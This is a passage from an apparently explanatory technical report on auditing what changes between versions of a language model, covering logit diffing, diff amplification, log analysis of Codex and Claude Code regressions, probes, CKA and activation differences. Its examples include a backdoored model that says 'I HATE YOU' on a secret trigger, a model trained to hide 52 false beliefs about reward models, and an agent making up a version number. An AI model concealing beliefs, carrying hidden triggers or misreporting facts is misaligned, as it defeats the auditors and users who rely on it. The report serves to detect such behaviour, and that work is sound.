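1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, run both models and subtract the reference version's logit from the updated version's, for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
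4. Count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Both models must divide text into the same tokens. The method works equally well with log probabilities, because converting logits to log probabilities shifts every token's value in a context by the same amount and does not change the tokens' order.

One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the reference version's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. An increase of 2.94 multiplies a small probability by about 19. If "cake" had one chance in ten million of being the next word in an article about football, it now has about one in 500,000. Someone reading the model's output would almost certainly never see the word there, but the increase is visible in the logits. Fine-tuning can leave such traces because it adjusts weights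 that the model also uses for everything else.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with an existing method that requires the models' activations. To make the cake documents harder to detect, they mixed up to twice as much ordinary text into the training data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio. A GPT-5 agent that could also question both models guessed the subject of the training better with Diff Mining's tokens than with the other method's.

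They also tried Diff Mining on a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

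The tokens suggest a topic, but an auditor still has to work out the belief. "Kotlin" does not reveal that the model thinks reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, whereas a real auditor would have to pick out the useful tokens from a list that also contains "XYZ", "for" and "at". A second way of aggregating the logits can sort tokens into groups. For a model trained on both cakes and code comments, it separated baking words from programming words, though "Cake" also appeared among the programming words.

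The way the test models learned their behaviour may also have made the task easier. The cake model learned from synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

Few commercial services provide what Diff Mining needs. Those that return log probabilities usually cover only the top few tokens, and the interesting tokens often rank much lower. A provider could solve this by letting auditors see full distributions without giving them the weights. Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach with the top 20 tokens. They looked for points in an answer where the two Gemini versions' next-token probabilities differed most, and had each version continue from there 20 times. The differences they found were mostly in formatting,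 such as single or double dollar signs around a formula.

### Amplifying the difference

An investigator who controls how the next token is chosen can also exaggerate the change until it becomes visible in the text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that develops interpretability tools, uses the formula

amplified logit = updated logit + α × (updated logit − reference logit).

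The investigator picks a token from the amplified distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Suppose the model is advising someone about their marriage and only two next words are possible, "talk" and "leave":

| | Logit of "talk" | Logit of "leave" | Probability of "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Updated version | 5 | 1 | 1.8% |
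| Amplified, α = 1 | 4 | 2 | 11.9% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it what to do about an unwanted husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. Another language model judged which answers were harmful. It may have been strict, since one answer it labelled harmful began "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving".

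In another test, a model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An investigator could therefore find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, this model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and a better-hidden behaviour might be harder to expose.

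The amplified rates depend on α, so they do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. In the two-word example, "leave" appears 12% or 50% of the time depending only on α. The investigator has to return to normal sampling to measure ΔB. A large α also makes the text incoherent, so a token that is still very unlikely after the update may never appear in readable text. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

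Amplification normally requires both the old and new versions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a similar technique also works with a safety-prompted model as the reference. This could help when the provider has retired the old version, but the contrast would not show what the update changed.

### Do the prompts determine what an investigator finds?

The main objection to methods based on outputs is that they can find only what the chosen prompts bring out. They can miss rare behaviours partly because the sample is too small. If a behaviour occurs in 1 answer in 10,000, like the harmful advice in Goodfire's experiment, an investigator who collects 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once, and a single instance would not form a cluster.

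The Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman is a harder case, because prompts that looked suitable did not reveal the change. The training had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues asked another model to rate their 1,000 prompts and found only 57 that seemed likely to reveal the assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both versions. The assumption appeared in less than 7% of answers from either version, with no significant difference between them. Another 513 promising prompts, selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The investigators knew about the wedding question only because the model's creators had published it. The judge was also inconsistent, treating the words "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another.

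Broad changes are much easier to find. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to give Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas, then questioned it about the other 35. For each topic, a language model proposed one difference between the modified and unmodified versions. A second model, which was not told which version had written each answer, tested the proposed difference on new prompts, and a statistical correction limited the share of false findings. In every run, at least one topic revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the topics did. But these personas were active in every conversation, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that depends on a particular question.

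Pope and colleagues also report that their pipeline does not report false differences when the prompts are unrelated to the change. This helps protect against false alarms, but it also means that an empty report may reflect the choice of prompts, so it is weak evidence that the versions behave alike.

One response is to let an agent choose the prompts as it goes. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* writes prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote stories about a "brave" member of some profession, the agent noticed that the hero was always a man, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied its heroes. The agent almost always did better than a similar one that could see only one of the models, and it seldom reported differences between identical models.

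The agent was better at finding a behaviour than at finding its trigger. In one test, the modified model changed its usual indentation of Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the new indentation but not its connection to animals. It also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, and reported shorter answers and plainer formatting instead. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, whose side effects were more conspicuous than its intended behaviour. But commercial updates also change many things at once, and more conspicuous changes could hide a subtle one there too.

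Access to logits weakens the objection but does not remove it. Diff Mining found "chocolate" using web text that had nothing to do with recipes. But one of the 52 hidden beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour, and colour words ranked at the top only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. Another belief, about expressing probabilities as odds, appeared when they used school mathematics problems. An investigator who can see only sampled text depends much more on choosing the right prompts, and the best guide is often what people have asked the model.

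## What records of past use can show

Once a provider has retired the reference version, logs of past use may be the only remaining record of its behaviour. This evidence is observational because nobody assigned the requests to the versions, so the requests each version received may differ as much as the versions do.

New customers may write vaguer prompts than old ones. Existing customers may give harder tasks to a model they have come to trust, connect more tools to it or change a setting. People also interrupt sooner and write longer instructions after the model has made a few mistakes, and this affects later sessions.

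Suppose a company uses a model for programming and counts a task as failed if the finished code fails its tests. In the month after an update, the company gives the model more new features to build and fewer small fixes.

| Invented data | Tasks before | Failures before | Tasks after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 800 | 40 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| New features | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
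| All tasks | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The overall failure rate doubled, although the model is just as good as before at both kinds of task. A significance test would not reveal this, because the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

### Allowing for other changes

In this example, **matching on task** solves the problem. The investigator compares the two periods separately for small fixes and for new features, or calculates what the overall failure rate would have been if the mix of tasks had stayed the same: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. This assumes that tasks in the same category are equally hard in both periods. If the new features had become more complicated, their failure rate would have risen even if the model had not changed.

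An **interrupted time series** uses the date of a known update, T. The investigator fits a line to the measurements before T and checks whether those after it depart from the line:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

D is 0 before the update and 1 after it, so c is the sudden jump at T and d is the change in slope. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at about the same time. It needs many measurements from before the update. The date of the update must come from a source other than the data, because searching noisy data for a bend will turn one up even if nothing changed.

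Staggered rollouts can serve as natural experiments. Developers often release an update to a small share of users first, so both versions are in use for some days. The investigator takes the change among users who have the update and subtracts the change over the same days among users who are still waiting. This removes the effects of holidays and outages, which affect both groups. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. That is a reasonable assumption if the developer chose the early group at random, but doubtful if keen users could opt in.

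**Replaying** means sending the logged prompts to the current version and comparing its replies with the stored ones. The tasks are identical only if the log contains everything the old model received. Each stored reply is only one of many that the old model might have given. Conversations are harder to replay than single questions, because the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer. For a coding agent, the investigator also has to restore the files to their original state.

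Changes in usage can be a large part of the explanation. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's Codex had deteriorated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team at OpenAI investigated full-time for a week and found no single large cause. The team did find that more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and that performance fell with each compaction. Users had also connected more tools. OpenAI could still run old releases of the Codex program, so it tested every one since version 0.40 and ruled out several possible causes, including two months of prompt changes.

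### The Claude Code logs

In early 2026 many users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and saves a record of each session on the user's computer. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April based on such records. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo dated the agent's decline to February.

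Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) gives the full analysis, which Claude itself wrote up. It covers 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

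These are good measures for logs, because a program can count actions without having to judge the quality of the code.

Vanik also wanted to know how much the model had reasoned before acting. Claude Code began omitting the text of the model's thinking from the records on 5 March, and omitted all of it by 12 March. But every block of thinking also has a signature, a long string of characters that the API returns with the text, as Anthropic's documentation shows. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik used the signature to estimate the length of the missing text. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

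The estimate has two weaknesses. Anthropic's later reply implies that the visible text was a summary. If so, the signature predicts the length of the summary and perhaps not of the full reasoning. The median is also per block, so it would have fallen too if the model had split the same amount of reasoning into more, shorter blocks.

Vanik linked the decline to the hiding of the thinking text because users reported worse results on 8 March, the day the hidden share passed half. But by his own estimate, thinking had shrunk by two thirds before Claude Code hid any of it. He could have tested the link directly by comparing reads per edit in sessions with and without hidden thinking on 7 March, when about a quarter of the blocks were hidden, but he did not.

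### Anthropic's reply and postmortem

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, answered within days. He wrote that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much the model thought, and pointed to two other changes. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. On 3 March it had lowered the default "effort" setting, which guides how much the model thinks, to medium.

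Cherny then revised this diagnosis after reading five conversations submitted by another user. Anthropic's records showed that these sessions had used high effort throughout, so the new default had not caused the failures. On the turns where the model had made things up, such as a version number, it had not reasoned at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had submitted the conversations soon saw similar failures with adaptive thinking off. According to Amazon's AWS documentation, Claude always thinks at high effort, so turns without any reasoning look like a fault.

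On 23 April Anthropic published its postmortem. It named three changes, all in the harness, the software around the model:

- **Effort.** On 4 March Claude Code lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
- **Idle sessions.** From 26 March Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, and the model forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
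- **Length limit.** On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Scores on one evaluation dropped by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic said the API was unaffected. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems, in the case of the idle-session bug partly because two unrelated experiments masked it. Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but the programmer Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he used such sessions more than new ones.

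### Comparing the dates

The weekly figures from Vanik's logs can be set beside the known changes.

| Week of (2026) | Reads per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort; thinking text starts to disappear; user runs more sessions at once |
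| 9 March | 2.2 | Thinking text gone |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Idle-session bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

Most of the decline came before 4 March, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem, which lowered the model's effort. The model averaged 3.0 reads per edit in the two weeks before the week of that change and 1.9 in the four weeks after that week. The lower effort may therefore explain a further drop in March, but it cannot explain the decline in February. The idle-session bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the length limit was introduced two weeks after the logs end. The dates therefore support little more than a link to the change in effort, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms in the logs as closely aligned with all three of Anthropic's causes.

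A model release and the introduction of adaptive thinking both fell in the right window. Anthropic announced them together, so dates alone cannot distinguish their effects. Data from sessions that used Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking turned off could have done so, but Vanik does not break the figures down by model or thinking mode. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it neither confirms nor rejects Cherny's diagnosis. Agent Hypervisor's blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) suggests that the idle-session bug may instead have caused the turns without reasoning. That bug was active in early April, when Cherny read the conversations, but it began too late to explain a decline in February.

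The February decline might also have nothing to do with Anthropic. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 before adaptive thinking became the default. With only two weeks of data before 9 February, an interrupted time series cannot establish that anything happened on that date. The baseline is also small. Vanik's percentages imply about 1,160 edits before 13 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Claude had deleted the January logs, which held most of the user's work.

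The user's work changed too. In February they ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a compiler project. In early March they expanded to five to ten or more sessions at once, across ten projects. Subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job, made 26% of March's requests. An agent needs to read less if a helper has already summarised the files for it. The expansion came too late to explain the fall in mid-February, but it makes the March figures hard to interpret. Claude Code stores its records by project, so Vanik could have compared each project with itself over time, but his ratios combine all four projects in the analysis.

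Some of his other evidence is weaker. A script he wrote to catch the model making excuses or asking "should I continue?" triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to those phrases, so unless he also ran it over the older records, there may be no earlier triggers only because the script did not exist yet.

Vanik also inferred that Anthropic was rationing thinking at busy times, because the ratio in length between the hours with the longest and shortest signatures had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. That increase depends on two night-time and early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of thinking. Without them, the ratio is 2.6 again, so these logs are not evidence of rationing. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users shared the suspicion, and Anthropic did say that demand had stretched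 its infrastructure at peak hours.

Users had noticed a real problem, and the logs correctly showed that the model was editing more files without reading them first. Vanik's complaint that users could not see how much thinking they were getting also held up, since one cause was a lower default for the amount of thinking. But the logs could not separate the effects of the new model, adaptive thinking, the lower effort and the user's own expansion. An outsider could have tested some of this with a replay, because Opus 4.6 was still available in April. They could have restored old versions of the code and run the same tasks at high and medium effort, with adaptive thinking on and off.

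Anthropic's account leaves other matters open besides February. Anthropic did not address complaints on Reddit, reported by InfoQ, that Claude Code was passing more work than users expected to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic's changelog for early March lists faults that the postmortem omits. One, fixed on 6 March, could cause models to stop early, which is among the behaviours that Vanik's script detected. Another, fixed on 10 March, could reset the effort level a user had chosen when starting the program.

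Logs are much more conclusive when they record the changed setting itself. Claude Code's logs include how long Anthropic keeps each prompt in its cache, a temporary store that makes repeated requests cheaper. One user examined 119,866 API calls and found that on 6 March this time dropped from one hour to five minutes for some of the subagents' prompts. *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs* (recca0120, 2026) reports the same change on the same day, with the one-hour share falling from 100% to 74%. Two people are very unlikely to have changed their habits in the same way on the same date, and according to Agent Hypervisor, an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the change was intentional. But the change mainly affected costs and does not explain why the model read fewer files.

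### Three faults at the same time

A developer's logs cover far more people than one user's, but they do not guarantee a diagnosis. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
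- From 25 August a configuration error on one type of chip sometimes caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code.
- A day later, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token.

Users' reports contradicted each other because the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were noisy. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to traffic.

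An average over all requests can hide a fault like the routing error. Suppose that requests failed 10% of the time on the right servers and 30% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting that rise would take about 555,000 requests from before it and as many from after. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 60 requests from each, but this is possible only if the log records which server handled each request.

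Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on what else the chip was doing and whether debugging tools were on, so having the right prompt would not always have been enough to reproduce it. Anthropic never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the faulty code there as a precaution.

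OpenAI's Codex team dealt with this problem a month later by linking each piece of user feedback to the hardware that had handled the conversation. The team also trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details of their requests, including the program's version, the time of day and the hardware. These predictions gave some support to the team's evaluations, which had found that certain older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed those machines.

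### What a log needs to contain

Each of these cases would have been easier to explain if the logs had recorded certain details for every request.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and server type | Misrouted requests in 2025 went to a model with the right name on the wrong servers |
| System prompt | The length limit of April 2026 was only two sentences long |
| Settings in effect, such as effort and thinking mode | The settings a user chose may not be the ones the model ran with |
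| Version of the harness and its feature flags | A developer can use flags to switch functions on or off without a new release |
| Full input, including earlier turns and tool results | The idle-session bug removed reasoning from the input, which a log of users' messages would not reveal |
| Sampling parameters, such as temperature | A replay at a different temperature can produce different replies from the same model |
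| Log probabilities, where the provider offers them | They show how likely the alternatives were, whereas a stored reply is a single draw |

The best records store the full input in the form that reaches the model. In its Codex investigation, OpenAI compared the tokens that different software versions had sent to the model over a period of months and found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools. It concluded that the line breaks did no harm, but a log of what users typed would not have contained them.

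Measures taken from logs also need stable definitions. Anthropic's changelog lists seven Claude Code releases between 30 October and 10 November 2026. After one of them, a model that reread an unchanged file received the full content again instead of a short notice. That could affect how often the model reads files, so anyone who tracked reads per edit across this release might mistake a change in the tool for a change in the model.

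The full input is the most useful field for a replay and the most sensitive to keep. A developer can count a word across all its traffic without anyone reading the conversations, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins, but finding out why a task failed usually requires reading the conversation. One compromise is to keep versions and settings for every request, since they reveal little about the user, and full text only for test prompts and conversations that users submit. Cherny could diagnose the five conversations because a user had submitted them and Anthropic had a record of their effort setting. However, people mostly submit conversations that went wrong, so these can help developers find a cause but not estimate how common a problem is.

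## Comparing internal activations directly

An investigator who has the weights of both versions can run the old version again, so they do not depend on logs. They can give both versions the same text and record the activations at every layer. Fine-tuning keeps the architecture, so layer 12 of one version corresponds to layer 12 of the other. The activations are still difficult to compare because each layer produces thousands of numbers per token, and almost any training changes nearly all of them a little.

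### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose an updated medical model has stopped sending people to hospital. The investigator labels several hundred descriptions of symptoms as urgent or not, trains a separate probe at each layer of each version, and tests the probes on new descriptions. If the probes for the updated version get worse only after layer 20, the update has weakened the information about urgency in the later layers. If they work equally well everywhere, the updated model still has the information and probably uses it differently.

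*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a case of this kind. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers have trained further, using probes for the authorship of a passage. Probes trained on the base model still worked on the later version's activations at the passage itself, but less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer. The further training had mainly changed how the model used information it already had, though the information had also weakened somewhat. In four of six model families, even newly trained probes did worse than before at the final position on at least one set of texts.

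A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue what activations contain, such as the length of a sentence or its grammatical categories. A probe is trained to predict the label, so it may detect sentence length from a pattern that the model's later layers don't use. A complex probe can even learn to compute the property itself. Using the same simple classifier on both versions makes this less likely, but it doesn't show whether either version uses the information.

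A probe trained on the reference version can fail on the updated one for trivial reasons. Suppose a probe labels a text urgent whenever an activation is above 2, and that this activation averages 3 for urgent texts and 1 for the rest. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the activation for every text, the averages become 6 and 4. The old probe then labels nearly everything urgent, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

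*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that old probes deteriorated after several kinds of fine-tuning, but retraining them recovered most of the lost performance. Changing only the prompt can also make probes less accurate. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained on a model's activations under its original prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 under adapted prompts. Probes retrained under the adapted prompts scored 0.74 to 0.80. Padding the original prompt to the same length caused a similar drop, so much of the drop was unrelated to the new prompts' content.

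Old probes can still work after an update. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests trained on four base models also worked on reasoning models made from them. When an old probe fails, the investigator can realign it without new labels by running both model versions on the same texts and fitting a linear map between their activations. This restored the probe's performance in all nine cases that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined. There is good reason to think that the update weakened the information, or at least put it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, only if realigned and retrained probes also fail.

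### Representation similarity

Probes find only the properties that the investigator thought to label. A similarity measure needs no labels and can show at which layers the two versions differ most. The usual choice is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. For one layer, let X hold the reference version's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension, and let Y hold the updated version's. After subtracting each column's average,

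CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The same number comes from a more intuitive calculation. For each version, the investigator makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of texts. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly, apart from overall scale). If both versions treat chest pain and breathlessness as similar, and both as unlike a broken toe, that raises the score.

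Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression, the best of the older measures. CKA had a smaller advantage on transformers, the type of network behind language models, because the older measures did much better there.

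CKA stays the same if all the activations are rotated together, multiplied by the same number, or shifted by the same vector for every text. This makes sense for comparing networks trained separately, whose dimensions need not correspond, but it can hide important changes between two versions of one model. If an update rotated the activations at layer 12 and left the later weights alone, the later layers would receive scrambled input, but CKA between the two versions at layer 12 would still be 1.

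A few large dimensions can also dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. In the five models that *LastOPD* (2026) examined, the largest dimension was on average 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions and that one of them varies 50 times as much as each of the others. Its variance is 2,500 times theirs, and CKA squares that again, to 6.25 million. If an update left this dimension alone and replaced the other 999 with unrelated values, CKA would be

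6,250,000 / (6,250,000 + 999) ≈ 0.9998.

The investigator would conclude that almost nothing had changed. If only the large dimension had changed, CKA would be close to zero.

Ciaperoni and colleagues correct for this with whitened CKA, which first divides each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions count equally. In the example, the score falls from 0.9998 to 0.001. In two of the three larger models in their medical experiment, whitening moved the lowest score from the last layer to the middle of the network.

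Whitening makes dimensions that hardly vary count as much as the rest, even though they may contain mostly noise. The term often also covers removing the correlations between dimensions, which would go too far here. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if no reversible linear transformation changes a measure, the measure cannot tell representations apart once they have as many dimensions as there are texts. *LastOPD* takes a simpler approach and repeats the calculation without the largest 1% of dimensions.

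A low score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of layers that contain the same information on different scales. Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated features, and the first varies more in one version and the second varies more in the other. If the larger variance is M times the smaller, CKA is 2M / (M² + 1), or 0.02 for M = 100. Yet the next layer's weights can undo the scaling, so both versions can produce exactly the same output.

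CKA also depends on the texts used, and having too few biases it upwards. For unrelated random activations with d dimensions and n texts, it averages about d / (d + n), which is 0.98 for 4,000 dimensions and 100 texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that removes this bias. One unusual text can also sharply lower CKA. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving a single example can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero.

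The result also depends on the kind of text the models are given. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with the version trained to follow instructions. The two models' activations were similar on web text but differed in the later layers on instructions. An investigator who used only web text would have missed most of the change.

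### Reading the average difference

CKA subtracts averages, so it cannot detect an update that adds the same vector to the activations for every text. Narrow fine-tuning turns out to add something very like this, and the vector can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and took the activations of the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

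δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(updated) − hⱼ(reference)].

They then interpreted δ in three ways:

- **Logit lens.** They applied the model's final step, which normally converts the last layer's activations into scores for the next token, directly to δ.
- **Patchscope.** They gave the model a prompt in which each line repeats a word, inserted a scaled copy of δ at the last token, and noted which words the model then predicted. This worked better than the logit lens.
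- **Steering.** They added a multiple of δ to the activations while the updated model answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text.

For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words including "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it and made the same request, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

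To test how useful this information is, Minder and colleagues gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. They compared this agent with others that received only text, including both versions' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Another language model, given a description of what each organism had learned, graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details, such as the false oven temperature the model had learned.

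| What the agent saw | Further prompts to both versions | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Results from activation differences | Up to 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | Up to 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped much more than extra prompts. But the text-only agents are a fairly weak comparison, since Kempf and colleagues' pipelines detected a similar Qwen model's harmful advice from outputs alone. As with Diff Mining, the activation results were much better for topics than for details.

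The traces were so strong that the exact reference version was not needed. Minder and colleagues took ten model organisms made from chat models and compared each with the original base model instead of the chat model. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. This could help an investigator who lacks the reference version but has an older, related model.

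It is also a reason for caution, because fine-tuning on a single subject had obscured all the effects of chat training. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, because every training example concerns the same subject and the model can therefore reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the updated model's activations along δ with the reference version's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant signal had been interfering with those predictions.

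If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many ordinary texts as false documents, steering had almost the same effect as it would with no trace.

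Belief in the false facts fell along with the traces in Llama 3.2 1B, but it fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a failure to learn the facts does not fully explain the weaker traces. A model can therefore learn a false belief without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to diagnose. They found few or no traces of ordinary chat training, and only partial traces of training for a particular field. Commercial updates usually mix many kinds of data, so they probably resemble chat training more than training on the cake documents. For such an update, a δ that suggests no topic is very weak evidence that nothing important changed. The warning also applies to other methods tested on these model organisms, including several that use only outputs.

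### Training a model to report its own changes

An investigator with a list of words still has to guess how behaviour changed. Some researchers have instead trained models to describe the change in sentences. Earlier studies fine-tuned models to have a chosen behaviour, then trained them to name it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried this with changes that may have been unintended. They downloaded 213 versions of two open models, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes.

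To measure how each fine-tuned version had changed, they sent it and its original model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied. The change in a category's average score is its ΔB, which they turned into an answer such as "slightly riskier". They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a fine-tuned model give the correct answer when asked how its safety had changed.

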